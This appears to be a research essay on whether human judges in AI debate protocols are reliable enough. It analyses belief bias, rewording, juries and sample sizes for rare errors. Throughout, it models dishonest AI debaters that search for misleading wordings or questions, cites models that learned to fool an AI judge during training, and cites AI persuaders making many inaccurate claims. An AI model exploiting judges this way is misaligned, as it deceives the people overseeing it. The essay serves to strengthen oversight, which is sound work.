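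In three experiments, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, found that a syllogism's validity and the believability of its conclusion both substantially affected whether people accepted it. Believability mattered more when the syllogism was invalid. This is worse for debate than the reverse would be, because it helps a dishonest debater whose bad argument has a believable conclusion.

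Researchers have since questioned whether belief makes people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes a signal detection study which suggested that the apparent loss of ability may be an artefact of the usual statistical methods. If so, belief might only make people more willing to say "valid". An operator could partly correct for that by requiring more confidence before accepting believable claims, but couldn't restore an ability that judges had lost. Telling judges to stick to logic may not remove belief bias. In an experiment in *Debiasing by instruction*, the bias persisted even though the instructions stressed that a conclusion must follow necessarily.

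Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, moved from syllogisms to short political arguments, which are closer to what a debater might write. Participants rated their belief in eight claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and rated the quality of one argument about each. They recognized better arguments, but according to Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, agreement with the conclusion affected ratings in the first experiment roughly three times as much as argument quality did. A second experiment found the same pattern whether people stated their beliefs before or after rating the arguments.

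Whether argument quality or belief affects ratings more depends on how much the arguments differ in quality and how far apart the beliefs are. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (2025), a follow-up with 112 people, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues found that good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than internally inconsistent ones on a six-point scale. Moving from "extremely false" to "extremely true" on the belief scale added 1.2 points, or 0.2 per step, so two people would have to be more than three steps apart for belief to matter as much as quality. Quality would also have looked more important if the bad arguments had been much worse.

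The third experiment in the 2026 paper comes closest to testing rewording. Some of its arguments contradicted themselves, and their left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order to reach opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics.

These results don't show that people are irrational, because Bayesian accounts of reasoning also predict that prior beliefs affect how good an argument seems, as Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues point out. Someone with strong evidence that a conclusion is false has good reason to suspect a hidden flaw in any argument for it. A debate judge can reason this way, but it helps only when the judge's prior belief is true, and a dishonest debater will look for cases where it is false.

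### Order, speaker and style

The order of questions can change people's answers even when the wording stays the same. In an old survey, Americans were more willing to admit communist reporters if they had first been asked whether communist countries should admit American ones. Klein and colleagues also found this effect, using North Korea in the American version. It was small, at 0.30 standard deviations, and reached significance in only about a third of their 36 samples. An experimenter with a few hundred judges could easily miss an effect of that size.

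Debate researchers already take some precautions against order effects. In the experiment with ten unfamiliar technologies, both debaters wrote each round at the same time, and the researchers made a second version of every debate with the arguments swapped. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* explains that speaking in turn can favour the second speaker. Swapping stops order effects from favouring one side on average, but it doesn't make an individual judge less sensitive to order.

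Showing judges the evidence before the claim may also help. Evans and colleagues had asked their participants to think aloud, and Lambell, Evans and Handley note in *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task* that belief mainly influenced people who began with the conclusion. This is only a correlation, and people who reason poorly may also tend to start there. An experimenter could test whether the order matters by giving judges the same leaf question with the claim first or last.

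People's agreement with a statement also depends on who they think said it. Klein and colleagues showed people a quotation attributed to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden. Agreement was about a third of a standard deviation higher when the quotation was attributed to Washington. Judges should therefore not know which debater wrote a subclaim, especially if one debater has built up a reputation in earlier debates.

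AISI also points out that non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence and crispness. These cues may be informative when human experts don't optimise them. But a debater in training has an incentive to sound crisp and confident whether or not it is right, so the cues may stop being informative when judges need them. Psychologists call the ease of taking in a statement fluency, and some study how both fluency and belief affect reasoning. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* acknowledges a common complaint that research on belief bias has focused too long on classical syllogisms. A test for debate judges should therefore vary fluency in realistic leaf questions, for example by shortening sentences or replacing technical terms.

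### Whether expertise protects a judge

Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from framing. *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* reports that medical students or residents in Argentina showed almost every kind of framing effect before a course in statistics. The course reduced several of these effects, but on one question about a risky choice the students' bias reversed, so training may replace one sensitivity to wording with another.

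Evidence about judges in court is harder to apply. *Nudges for Judges* found that professional judges responded to explicit information about the cost of a prison sentence. But the cost is a relevant fact, so responding to it may be reasonable.

Selecting judges for their thinking style probably won't reduce framing effects much. Kühberger finds no consistent link between people's thinking style and their susceptibility to framing, and finds that skill with numbers has only a small effect. Some studies found smaller framing effects when people had to deliberate, so giving judges more time looks more promising than selecting them by thinking style.

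### Changes that have nothing to do with wording

Judges sometimes change their verdict even when they see exactly the same argument again. In *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) treat a court judge's prediction as a mixture of relevant facts and noise, which includes the effects of fatigue and the defendant's demeanour. A judge might decide the same file differently when tired, and an experimenter who had reworded the file in between could wrongly attribute the change to the wording.

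The effect of rewording is therefore

rate of changed verdicts after rewording − rate of changed verdicts after exact repetition.

Both second showings should come after the same delay. If a claim seems truer merely because the judge has seen it before, that effect changes both rates and mostly cancels out when they are compared.

As with two decompositions, the experimenter has to repeat both versions, and the excess is the square of the shift in the judge's probability of saying yes. If a judge says yes to the original 60% of the time and to the new wording 70% of the time, the excess is 0.1², or one percentage point. If the experimenter repeated only the original, the excess would appear negative, because the verdict changes in 46% of reworded pairs but in 48% of exact repeats of the original.

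An excess of one point seems tiny when the wording moves the judge by ten points. Detecting that excess reliably would take about 39,000 pairs of verdicts in each condition. An experimenter could instead detect the ten-point shift by comparing the shares of yes answers, which would take only about 350 verdicts on each wording.

The simple comparison can miss effects that cancel out. If a new wording moves half of the judges from a 30% chance of answering yes to 70%, and the other half from 70% to 30%, the overall share of yes answers stays at 50%. Verdicts would change in 58% of reworded pairs and 42% of exact repeats, so comparing those two rates would easily reveal the effect. DeKay's participants each saw only one frame, and he warns that his results may not hold for individuals. The ten-point effect is a net figure, so the wording may have affected a larger share of people.

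### A test with two kinds of edit

A judge who says yes to everything has no rewording sensitivity. To catch this, a test needs some edits that keep the meaning and others that change whether the claim is true. Suppose the claim is that a function returns an empty list if a file is missing, and the documentation confirms it. Putting the clause about the missing file first keeps the meaning, so the verdict should stay the same. Changing "an empty list" to "a list with one empty item" makes the claim false, so the verdict should change.

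| Judge | Verdict changes although the meaning stays | Verdict stays although the truth reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes to everything | 0% | 100% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Is right 95% of the time, with independent random errors | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The last judge isn't sensitive to wording, because they would also change their verdict 9.5% of the time if they saw exactly the same argument again. Judges who rely on style would do worse on the first kind of edit than on exact repeats, and judges who skim would do worse on the second. The experimenter also needs to know the right answers, since a judge who is wrong about both wordings gives the same verdict twice.

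Psychologists already use matched pairs to measure belief bias. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a test with four pairs of syllogisms. In each pair, the logic agrees with common belief in one syllogism and conflicts with it in the other. A pair counts as showing bias if the person gets only the first right. Someone with no bias who gets 80% of all syllogisms right would produce this pattern in 16% of pairs by chance. They would produce the opposite pattern equally often, so subtracting the number of pairs with the opposite pattern would remove the chance component.

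We couldn't learn much about debate in general from four pairs, or even from forty edits of one subclaim. Monin and Oppenheimer, in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, urge researchers to use many versions of their material, because an effect can vary from one version to another. A thousand judges who all see the same pair give a precise estimate for that pair only. Spreading the verdicts over hundreds of subclaims, with several wordings of each, would be better.

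### Who decides that two wordings mean the same

The test depends on someone sorting the edits correctly. A program can sometimes check that two expressions in computer code or formal mathematics are equivalent, but people have to judge ordinary language, and they may disagree for good reasons. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* rejects the idea that rational people must always treat logically equivalent statements alike. A speaker who calls a glass half empty instead of half full may be hinting that it used to be full, so the two descriptions can give a listener different information.

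Looking for hints in a speaker's wording is reasonable in ordinary conversation, but it is harder to defend in a debate. The debater chooses words to win, so a judge who looks for hints in them will learn what the debater wants the judge to think. For a leaf question, a reasonable standard is that two wordings should get the same verdict unless some possible state of the world would make one true and the other false.

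Raters other than the judges should apply this standard before anyone sees the verdicts. Otherwise an experimenter could dismiss every edit that moved the judges by deciding afterwards that it had changed the meaning. An opposing debater could also look for a case in which the two wordings mean different things. In the OpenAI physics debates, such a debater might have asked whether "the iceberg" included the air inside it. If the raters and the opponent all miss such an ambiguity, the experiment will record a reasonable change of verdict as sensitivity to rewording.

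Edits that leave something out should be in a separate category. Kühberger separates equivalent descriptions from those that emphasize different aspects of an issue, and only equivalent descriptions should count towards δ. But DeKay's results suggest that debaters would gain far more from changing the emphasis, so an experiment that excluded such edits would underestimate how much debaters can gain.

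### A debater who tries a hundred wordings

Most of these experiments compared two wordings chosen by a researcher, but a trained debater can generate many and keep the most persuasive. To illustrate the difference, let p be the probability that a judge says yes, and suppose that wordings with the same meaning shift the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by normally distributed random amounts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. A typical wording would then move a judge from 50% to about 62% or 38%. The most persuasive of 100 wordings would, on average, shift the log-odds by 2.5 standard deviations, or 1.25, which would move the judge from 50% to about 78%.

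| Wordings tried | Average shift of the best one | A judge who starts at 50% | A judge who starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 68% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 78% | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 83% | 4.9% |

Trying more wordings brings diminishing gains, and a judge who is nearly certain still rejects most false claims. But the error rate more than triples, from 1% to 3.4%, and even 1% is often too high for debate.

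The figure of 0.5 is an assumption, but it is roughly in line with DeKay's result. His two complete descriptions differed by 0.61 in log-odds, and if wordings vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, two random ones would typically differ by about 0.7. But DeKay studied a pair of wordings already famous for their effect, on a question of preference, so rewording a claim about a software library may change verdicts much less.

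The calculation also assumes that the debater knows exactly which wording will work best. If its predictions have a correlation of only 0.5 with the true shifts, the wording it picks from 100 moves the 50% judge to 65% instead of 78%. Debaters can improve their predictions during training, since they can learn from every verdict what persuades judges. Khan and colleagues already used a simple form of this search when they had a model pick the most persuasive of sixteen versions of each argument. With perfect knowledge, choosing from sixteen wordings would move a 50% judge to 71%.

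Because the shifts average zero here, an experiment that compared average verdicts across random wordings would find no bias, so the experimenter needs to measure the spread of the shifts. Sampling error inflates the measured spread a little. If 100 judges see each wording and about half say yes, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds, so a true spread of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.54. Even a correct estimate of the spread doesn't show whether a few rare wordings, the ones a debater would most like to find, have much larger effects than a normal distribution allows.

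Operators could take the final wording out of the debater's control by having another model rewrite each leaf question in several ways and giving the versions to different judges. If the rewrites kept the meaning intact, the debater would lose most of what it had gained from its wording. The debater could still choose which half of the evidence to mention, and a faithful rewrite would preserve that choice.

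## Whether average accuracy can support a guarantee against a debater who searches for errors

An accuracy test measures how often judges are wrong on questions an experimenter sampled, but in a recursive debate the debaters decide which question reaches the judge. Suppose a judge answered every physics question by applying Newton's laws. That judge would do very well on a sample of ordinary questions about bridges, cars and falling objects, but a dishonest debater would ask about objects moving at nearly the speed of light, where Newton's laws give wrong answers.

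In this example we know where the errors are, so the people running the debate could keep such questions away from the judge. Irving's 2025 post on systematic human error covers the harder case where people are wrong about some questions and nobody knows which.

### Letting one debater overwrite a few answers

The post proposes the assumption that

Pr[H is wrong about x] ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ,

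where H is the human and μ is a distribution that gives each question some probability of coming up. If ε is 0.001, the human is wrong on at most one question in a thousand drawn from μ.

Irving wants to adapt a procedure that would be safe with an error-free human so that it is also safe under this weaker assumption. In his protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob also chooses a rule that marks certain questions. Whenever the human is asked a marked question, Bob can replace the human's answer with any he likes. The questions he marks can have a total probability of at most ε under μ.

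Suppose Alice's statement is false. The questions the human gets wrong have a total probability of at most ε, so Bob can mark exactly those and correct the answers. The debate then runs as if the human never erred, and Alice loses. If her statement is true, Bob will instead mark the questions her argument depends on most and replace right answers with wrong ones. Alice wins only if her argument survives the most damaging changes he can make. Irving concludes that, when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to errors on an ε-fraction of questions.

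This standard is hard to meet. Suppose there are a million equally likely questions and ε is 0.001, so Bob can overwrite 1,000 answers. If Alice's argument needs 20 subclaims to be true and each rests on one question, Bob can defeat it by overwriting one answer. If she settles each subclaim by a majority vote over many questions, she needs at least 2,001 questions per subclaim, because Bob can turn 1,000 yeses into noes. The human's own 1,000 errors might fall on the same subclaim, so she needs 4,001 to be certain of winning. Majorities of five protected the software update against independent errors, but they are far too small when an opponent chooses where the errors fall.

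Bob's rule has to cover every possible question, so he can't write it down. Irving solves this by borrowing from cross-examination. The people running the debate save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the argument begins. When the debate reaches a question, they ask Cliff whether to reject it and then reset him, so his answers can't depend on earlier ones. They also ask him about questions sampled from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. That check needs no human answers, because it counts rejections, not errors.

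The drawback is that Cliff may have to think out a great deal in advance. Irving suggests building Cliff up gradually during the debate, but he doesn't know how to do this when the same question can come up in different branches. He also leaves open what the protocol guarantees for debaters with limited computing power, who can overwrite only sets of questions they can describe efficiently.

### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters ask

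The assumption doesn't mean much until someone specifies the question distribution μ. Irving expects the natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, to be very different from the induced distribution of leaf questions in trained debates. Debaters could concentrate on questions that are rare in ordinary life and lie mostly within the small fraction that people get wrong.

The people running a debate can always learn the induced distribution by watching the trained debaters, whereas they may not know the natural one. But knowing which questions come up doesn't show how often people answer them correctly, so the bound on errors remains an assumption for both distributions.

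A simple calculation shows how far a test on one distribution can vouch for another. Let μ be the distribution in the test, ν the distribution in the debates, and E the set of questions on which the judge is wrong. If no question is more than C times as likely in the debates as in the test, then

Pr[wrong in debates] = Σ ν(x) ≤ C Σ μ(x) ≤ Cε,

where both sums run over the questions in E. The condition also means that the debaters' questions must cover at least 1/C of the test distribution.

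| C | Smallest share of the test distribution the debaters can use | Highest possible error rate in debates when ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% |

Suppose a test has a million equally likely questions, and the judge gets 1,000 of them wrong. If the debaters use only 2,000 of the million, equally often, each of those is 500 times as likely to come up as in the test. The 2,000 could include all 1,000 questions the judge gets wrong, and then half the judge's answers would be wrong.

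That is the worst case. Debaters who picked their 2,000 questions without regard to where the judge errs would include only about two errors. Even a debater who recognized only half of the errors, and mistook 1% of the other questions for errors, would get wrong answers from the judge on 4.8% of the questions it picked, 48 times the error rate in the test. As with the calibrated judge who is always wrong, the damage depends on how well the debater can tell where the judge will fail.

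The bound may also be unusable in practice, because a leaf question about one particular pull request has probably never appeared in any test. Its probability under μ is then zero, and no finite C exists. An experimenter could instead compare how often each kind of question appears. Questions about version numbers, for example, might be only three times as common in debates as in the test. But then the bound holds only if debaters don't pick the most misleading questions of each kind, and they have a strong incentive to pick them.

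### How anyone could know ε

A commenter on Irving's post asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions that matter have no true answers to compare with the human ones. Irving replied that spending more, for instance on a team of experts with plenty of time, can sometimes produce more accurate answers. If it does, and if μ is known, comparing the experts' answers with the judges' gives some information about ε. This would catch slips and gaps in knowledge, but not mistakes that the experts share with the judges.

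Irving's other suggestion was to choose ε based on usefulness rather than safety. Developers would raise ε until debate stopped being useful for the intended work, then lower it a little. He admitted that this isn't a great option, though he expects to need it for a number of safety settings. The choice of ε determines how many errors Bob can correct but doesn't affect how many errors people make. If debate is useful only up to an ε of 0.1% and people are wrong on 1% of questions, Bob can't mark all their errors, and the proof that false statements lose no longer applies.

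The commenter also wondered which true statements have arguments that are robust enough, and offered an analogy. Suppose the human is replaced by an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually halt, and the debate is about one program, T. If ε is a fraction of all programs, Bob can overwrite every answer that bears on T, because those answers are a tiny part of the total. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. The commenter wasn't sure how relevant this was and asked whether Bob chooses his rule after seeing the question. It seems that he does in the version with Cliff, where the debate starts with the question and the copying comes second.

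I think the objection applies to quite ordinary claims.

Whether one function in a pull request is correct may depend on only fifty questions about a single file. Those fifty are far less than a thousandth of all the questions people answer, so Bob can overwrite the answers to all of them.

A narrower μ would help Alice. If μ covers only the 5,000 questions that could come up about this pull request, an ε of 0.001 lets Bob overwrite just five answers. But the assumption must then hold for each pull request separately, with at most five human errors in every 5,000 questions. A low average error rate across pull requests can't establish that, because people could average 0.1% by getting 10% of the questions wrong on one pull request in a hundred and none wrong on the other 99.

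Making Bob choose his rule before he hears the question would also help, since he couldn't tailor it to one claim. An all-knowing Bob could still correct every human error, because the errors are the same whatever the debate is about. A real AI system would have to predict everything people get wrong to do the same.

### Programs that correct themselves

In some parts of mathematics, being right on average is enough to be right everywhere. Around 1990, the computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to use a program that is right on most inputs to get correct answers on the rest. Suppose a program P should multiply a number by 37 and keep the last six digits, but is wrong on 1,000 of the million possible inputs. An adversary picks an input x on which P fails. Instead of running P on x, the user picks a random six-digit number r and calculates

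P(x + r) − P(r),

keeping only the last six digits throughout. Since 37(x + r) − 37r = 37x, the result is right whenever P is right on both inputs. Taken separately, x + r and r are each equally likely to be any of the million numbers. The chance that P is wrong on at least one of them is therefore at most 0.2%, whatever x the adversary chose. A majority vote over five choices of r fails less than once in ten million times.

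Computer scientists call this property random self-reducibility, meaning that anyone can turn a given question into random questions and work out its answer from theirs. The adversary gains nothing by searching for errors, because the program never has to answer the adversary's question directly.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also showed how to test such programs without a list of right answers. One check is whether P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y) for random x and y. If this nearly always holds, P agrees with multiplication by some fixed number on nearly all inputs, though the number might be 38 instead of 37. Human judges can likewise pass consistency checks while being consistently wrong.

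Nobody knows how to correct a judge's answer to a question in ordinary language by using the judge's answers to random questions. If the judge is wrong about what a library function returns, an experimenter would need a set of random, ordinary-looking questions whose answers together determine what it returns. Rewording the original question or changing the names in it would not help, because the judge would still misunderstand the function in the same way.

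Theorists can add the missing structure artificially, using the algebraic rewriting that Irving wants the theory to exclude. They replace a yes-or-no function with a polynomial over a finite field, called its multilinear extension, which gives the same answers on the original inputs and also has values at many other points. These values constrain one another, but a human judge would have no idea what most of them are.

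### Testing again as the debaters learn

Experimenters could avoid the gap between the two distributions by testing judges on the questions that debaters currently bring. If judges are wrong on 0.1% of those questions, then 0.1% is the error rate in the debates, and C isn't needed. But training changes the questions. Suppose a misleading line of questioning appears in 0.1% of debates, and each training update doubles its odds because it helps debaters win. After ten updates, it appears in about half of all debates. Experimenters who tested judges before the first update would probably miss it or dismiss it as rare.

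Experiments with AI judges show that this worry is realistic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems with known answers, using an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. A model that trained alone against the judge learned to fool it. Adding an opponent reduced the problem and kept the judge's performance stable. Even so, Kenton and colleagues think that fooling the judge is the default outcome of debate training with current models unless the rules restrict the debaters. Zhou writes in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) that training without an opponent can fail even when the judge is the model itself, because a model's verdict on an answer it has been shown doesn't reliably track whether the answer is correct.

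Human judges may have different weaknesses from an AI judge. They also can't judge as many debates, so debaters would have fewer chances to learn from their verdicts. That protection is lost if developers train a model to imitate the human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, because debaters can then make unlimited attempts against that model.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a blog post on debates about code and logic, recommends an audit before using debate to produce rewards on a new distribution. The audit should check that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge responds to criticism by checking the claim instead of taking the critic's word for it. This is sensible advice, but an audit before training covers only the questions that untrained debaters ask. Experimenters would have to repeat it often enough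 that the debaters couldn't change much between audits.

### Guarantees that are averages themselves

Accuracy on a natural sample of leaf questions isn't enough to support a guarantee, even one that promises only that a system will be right on average, because the prover chooses the leaf questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, for example, count a debate protocol as successful if, in every equilibrium, Alice correctly answers almost all questions drawn from some distribution. That distribution covers the questions that open the debates, which the trainers choose, and not the leaf questions.

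Accuracy on the induced distribution is more useful here. In the last round of prover-estimator debate, a wrong answer from the judge changes the prover's reward by exactly 1, so if judges are wrong in a share ε of debates, the average reward changes by at most ε. In the software update example with 20 subclaims, an honest prover's guaranteed reward was 0.0025. Judges who are wrong 0.1% of the time could reduce this by at most 0.001, leaving at least 0.0015. With one more level of debate, the guaranteed reward falls to 0.000125, and the same error rate could reduce it by up to 0.001, eight times the guaranteed amount.

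Even this calculation covers only the debaters' current strategies. Whether honesty is an equilibrium depends on what a debater would gain by switching strategies, so the judge must also be accurate on the questions that would come up after a switch. If nobody has tried the new strategy yet, current debates may contain none of those questions.

The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues tolerates some errors because it requires a low-stakes setting. In such a setting, the most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions made before retraining can respond, is small compared with everything at stake. The sandboxed research agent would run for perhaps 12 hours at a time before a reset, which limits how many harmful actions it could coordinate. With continued training, the total loss compared with an aligned system would grow only with the square root of the number of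 decisions. The total loss after 10,000 decisions would be about ten times the total after 100, so the average loss per decision would fall to a tenth.

That result assumes a perfect training objective. Frequent retraining protects against a system drifting away from what the judges reward, but if judges consistently reward some false answer, continued training reinforces it, and the loss can keep growing in proportion to the number of decisions.

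### An opponent as strong as the real one

A test with a weak opponent can miss errors that a stronger one would find. Suppose one question in 10,000 would fool the judge, and a debater can recognize such a question. A debater who considers 1,000 questions has about a 10% chance of finding one, while a debater who considers 100,000 is almost certain to. Human volunteers who stand in for AI debaters would be more like the first, so a judge might go months without being fooled by them and still be fooled by a trained system within a day.

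AI systems also have an advantage in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people over 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the policy issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. The AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the elite debaters did. In the first two studies, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect larger than the AI average.

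The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. The AI systems still had an advantage of 4.1 points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed. The AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation with those limits and about 37 without them.

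People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The effects on opinion faded from about 13 points to 2 over five to ten months, but this offers little protection in a debate because the judge gives a verdict immediately.

These conversations had one persuader and no opponent, so they were closer to consultancy than to debate. They also concerned policy opinions, which have no correct answers to score. An equally capable AI opponent might have pointed out the false claims, but the experiments don't show how much that would have helped. They do show that a test in which people play the dishonest debater probably underestimates an AI system's ability to persuade.

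The result for slower, shorter messages suggests that strict word limits could remove much of this advantage, and a leaf question leaves little room for 37 claims. But a debater could still search through thousands of possible questions before writing anything, so an experimenter who matches the length of the real debates must also match the effort that goes into choosing the question.

### Judge hacking and juries

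Voudouris, Witte and Akata make a similar case in a 2026 paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they argue that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, so it is crucial to know how judges do on the worst claims an adversary could reach, which average performance doesn't reveal. They propose juries, preferably diverse ones, as a remedy.

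In a Cambridge talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) called juries only a partial remedy. They help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can amplify biases that jurors share.

Both effects can occur in the same jury. Suppose that on 99.9% of questions each juror is right 95% of the time, and on the remaining 0.1%, which are misleading, each is right only 30% of the time. The jurors answer independently. Replacing one judge with a majority vote of eleven has these effects:

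| | One judge | Eleven jurors |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on a random sample of questions | 5.1% | 0.09% |
| Error rate on the misleading questions | 70% | 92% |

In a test on sampled questions, the jury would look more than fifty times as reliable as the single judge, but it would do worse than the single judge against a debater who can find the misleading questions. Such a debater would choose questions on which most jurors tend to make the same mistake. Checking whether the jurors' errors are correlated would give little warning of this, because the correlation between two jurors would be less than 0.01 on the sampled questions.

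The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* reviews mathematical results showing that groups decide better than individuals, but only under suitable conditions. A debater has an incentive to avoid those conditions. Experiments with AI juries also show that voting adds little accuracy when judges make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge jury drawn from the top five models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

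Diversity among judges may help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also tested panels of seven AI judges who discussed a debate after reading it. Panels of different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% accuracy during the discussion, while panels of seven copies of one model went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The judges in the diverse panels also had different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped. In the panels of copies, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, while in the diverse panels such a judge was more likely to give up a wrong answer.

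These debaters couldn't choose their falsehoods, so the experiment didn't test a diverse panel against a debater who has learned to look for a falsehood that every panel member would believe.

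## How many judgments it takes to show that errors are very rare

After choosing which questions to test judges on, the people running a debate need to collect enough judgments to show that errors are as rare as the theory requires.

In the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate, a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable only if human errors are rare. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require a human to misjudge each piece with probability at most ε/(4n), whatever the human's other answers were. Here ε is the size of the errors about subclaims that the argument must withstand, and n is the length of the original question in bits. For ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000 (about 125 characters of text), the limit is 0.000025, or one error in 40,000 answers. With the same ε, the limit for a pull request of 10,000 characters is about one error in 3.2 million.

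### A test without a single error

Suppose judges answer N questions, and each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that they make no errors is (1 − p)ᴺ. The largest error rate that is still plausible after a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

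p ≈ 3/N.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons. Under this rule, a surgeon who has done 300 operations without a certain complication can be 95% confident only that its risk is below about 1%.

An experimenter needs about 120,000 judgments with no errors to show that judges err less than once in 40,000 answers. At two minutes each, that is 4,000 hours of work, or about two years for one full-time judge. Even then, the result covers only the average error rate over the questions tested, while the theory's limit applies to each piece of evidence separately.

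Judges who only just meet the limit would fail this test 95% of the time, because a single error in 120,000 answers is enough to fail. To pass four times out of five, they would have to err only about once in 540,000 answers.

A much smaller test provides very little evidence about errors this rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of a perfect score by comparing how likely it is under two different error rates. Judges who err once in 40,000 answers are only 1.3 times as likely to give 10,000 answers without an error as judges who err once in 20,000. For a perfect score to be ten times as likely from the more accurate judges, the test would need about 92,000 answers.

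### When judges make a few errors

If judges make k errors, the exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, finds the error rate p at which k or fewer errors would happen only 5% of the time:

Σ C(N, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k.

If a judge makes no errors in N judgments, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which the rule of three approximates as 3/N. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same method to AI control policies and finds that about 45 episodes without a failure show, with 90% confidence, that failures happen less than 5% of the time. These limits are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit with no errors is about 3.7/N.

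An experimenter who plans to tolerate some errors needs a larger test, but good judges are then more likely to pass it. The table shows tests for the limit of one error in 40,000.

| Errors allowed | Judgments needed | Chance that judges with half the permitted error rate pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 190,000 | 31% |
| 2 | 252,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 421,000 | 57% |
| 10 | 678,000 | 77% |

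The experimenter has to choose a row in advance. Suppose they plan for no errors, see one in the first 120,000 judgments, and decide to continue to 190,000. Judges whose error rate is exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and every further extension would raise that percentage.

Some methods allow for repeated looks at the data. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) calculate a limit on the probability that the next trial reveals a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The limit remains valid whenever the tester decides to stop. This could suit debate well, since experimenters can prepare for a known weakness in judges but not for an unknown one. The basic method assumes that each test question is an independent draw from the questions the system will face in use. An extension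 covers draws from a different distribution, provided the tester knows how the two distributions differ.

### How much the prior decides

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the error rate is below the limit, which is usually what people want to know. But it needs a prior, which describes beliefs about the error rate before the test. A convenient prior is the beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* wrong judgments and *b* right ones. After *k* errors in *N* judgments, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *N* − *k*).

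Suppose judges answer 30,000 questions without an error. The probability that they err less than once in 40,000 answers depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior | Probability before the test | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|
| All error rates equally likely, Beta(1, 1) | 0.0025% | 53% |
| Jeffreys prior, another standard "neutral" choice, Beta(½, ½) | 0.3% | 78% |
| Expects about one error in 1,000, Beta(2, 2,000) | 0.1% | 19% |
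| Already confident, Beta(1, 100,000) | 92% | 96% |

The first two priors are both meant to express ignorance, yet they lead to quite different conclusions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about this and recommends basing the prior on real information instead. That is sensible if the information exists, but it can make the result depend mostly on the prior. In the last row, almost all of the final confidence was there before the test.

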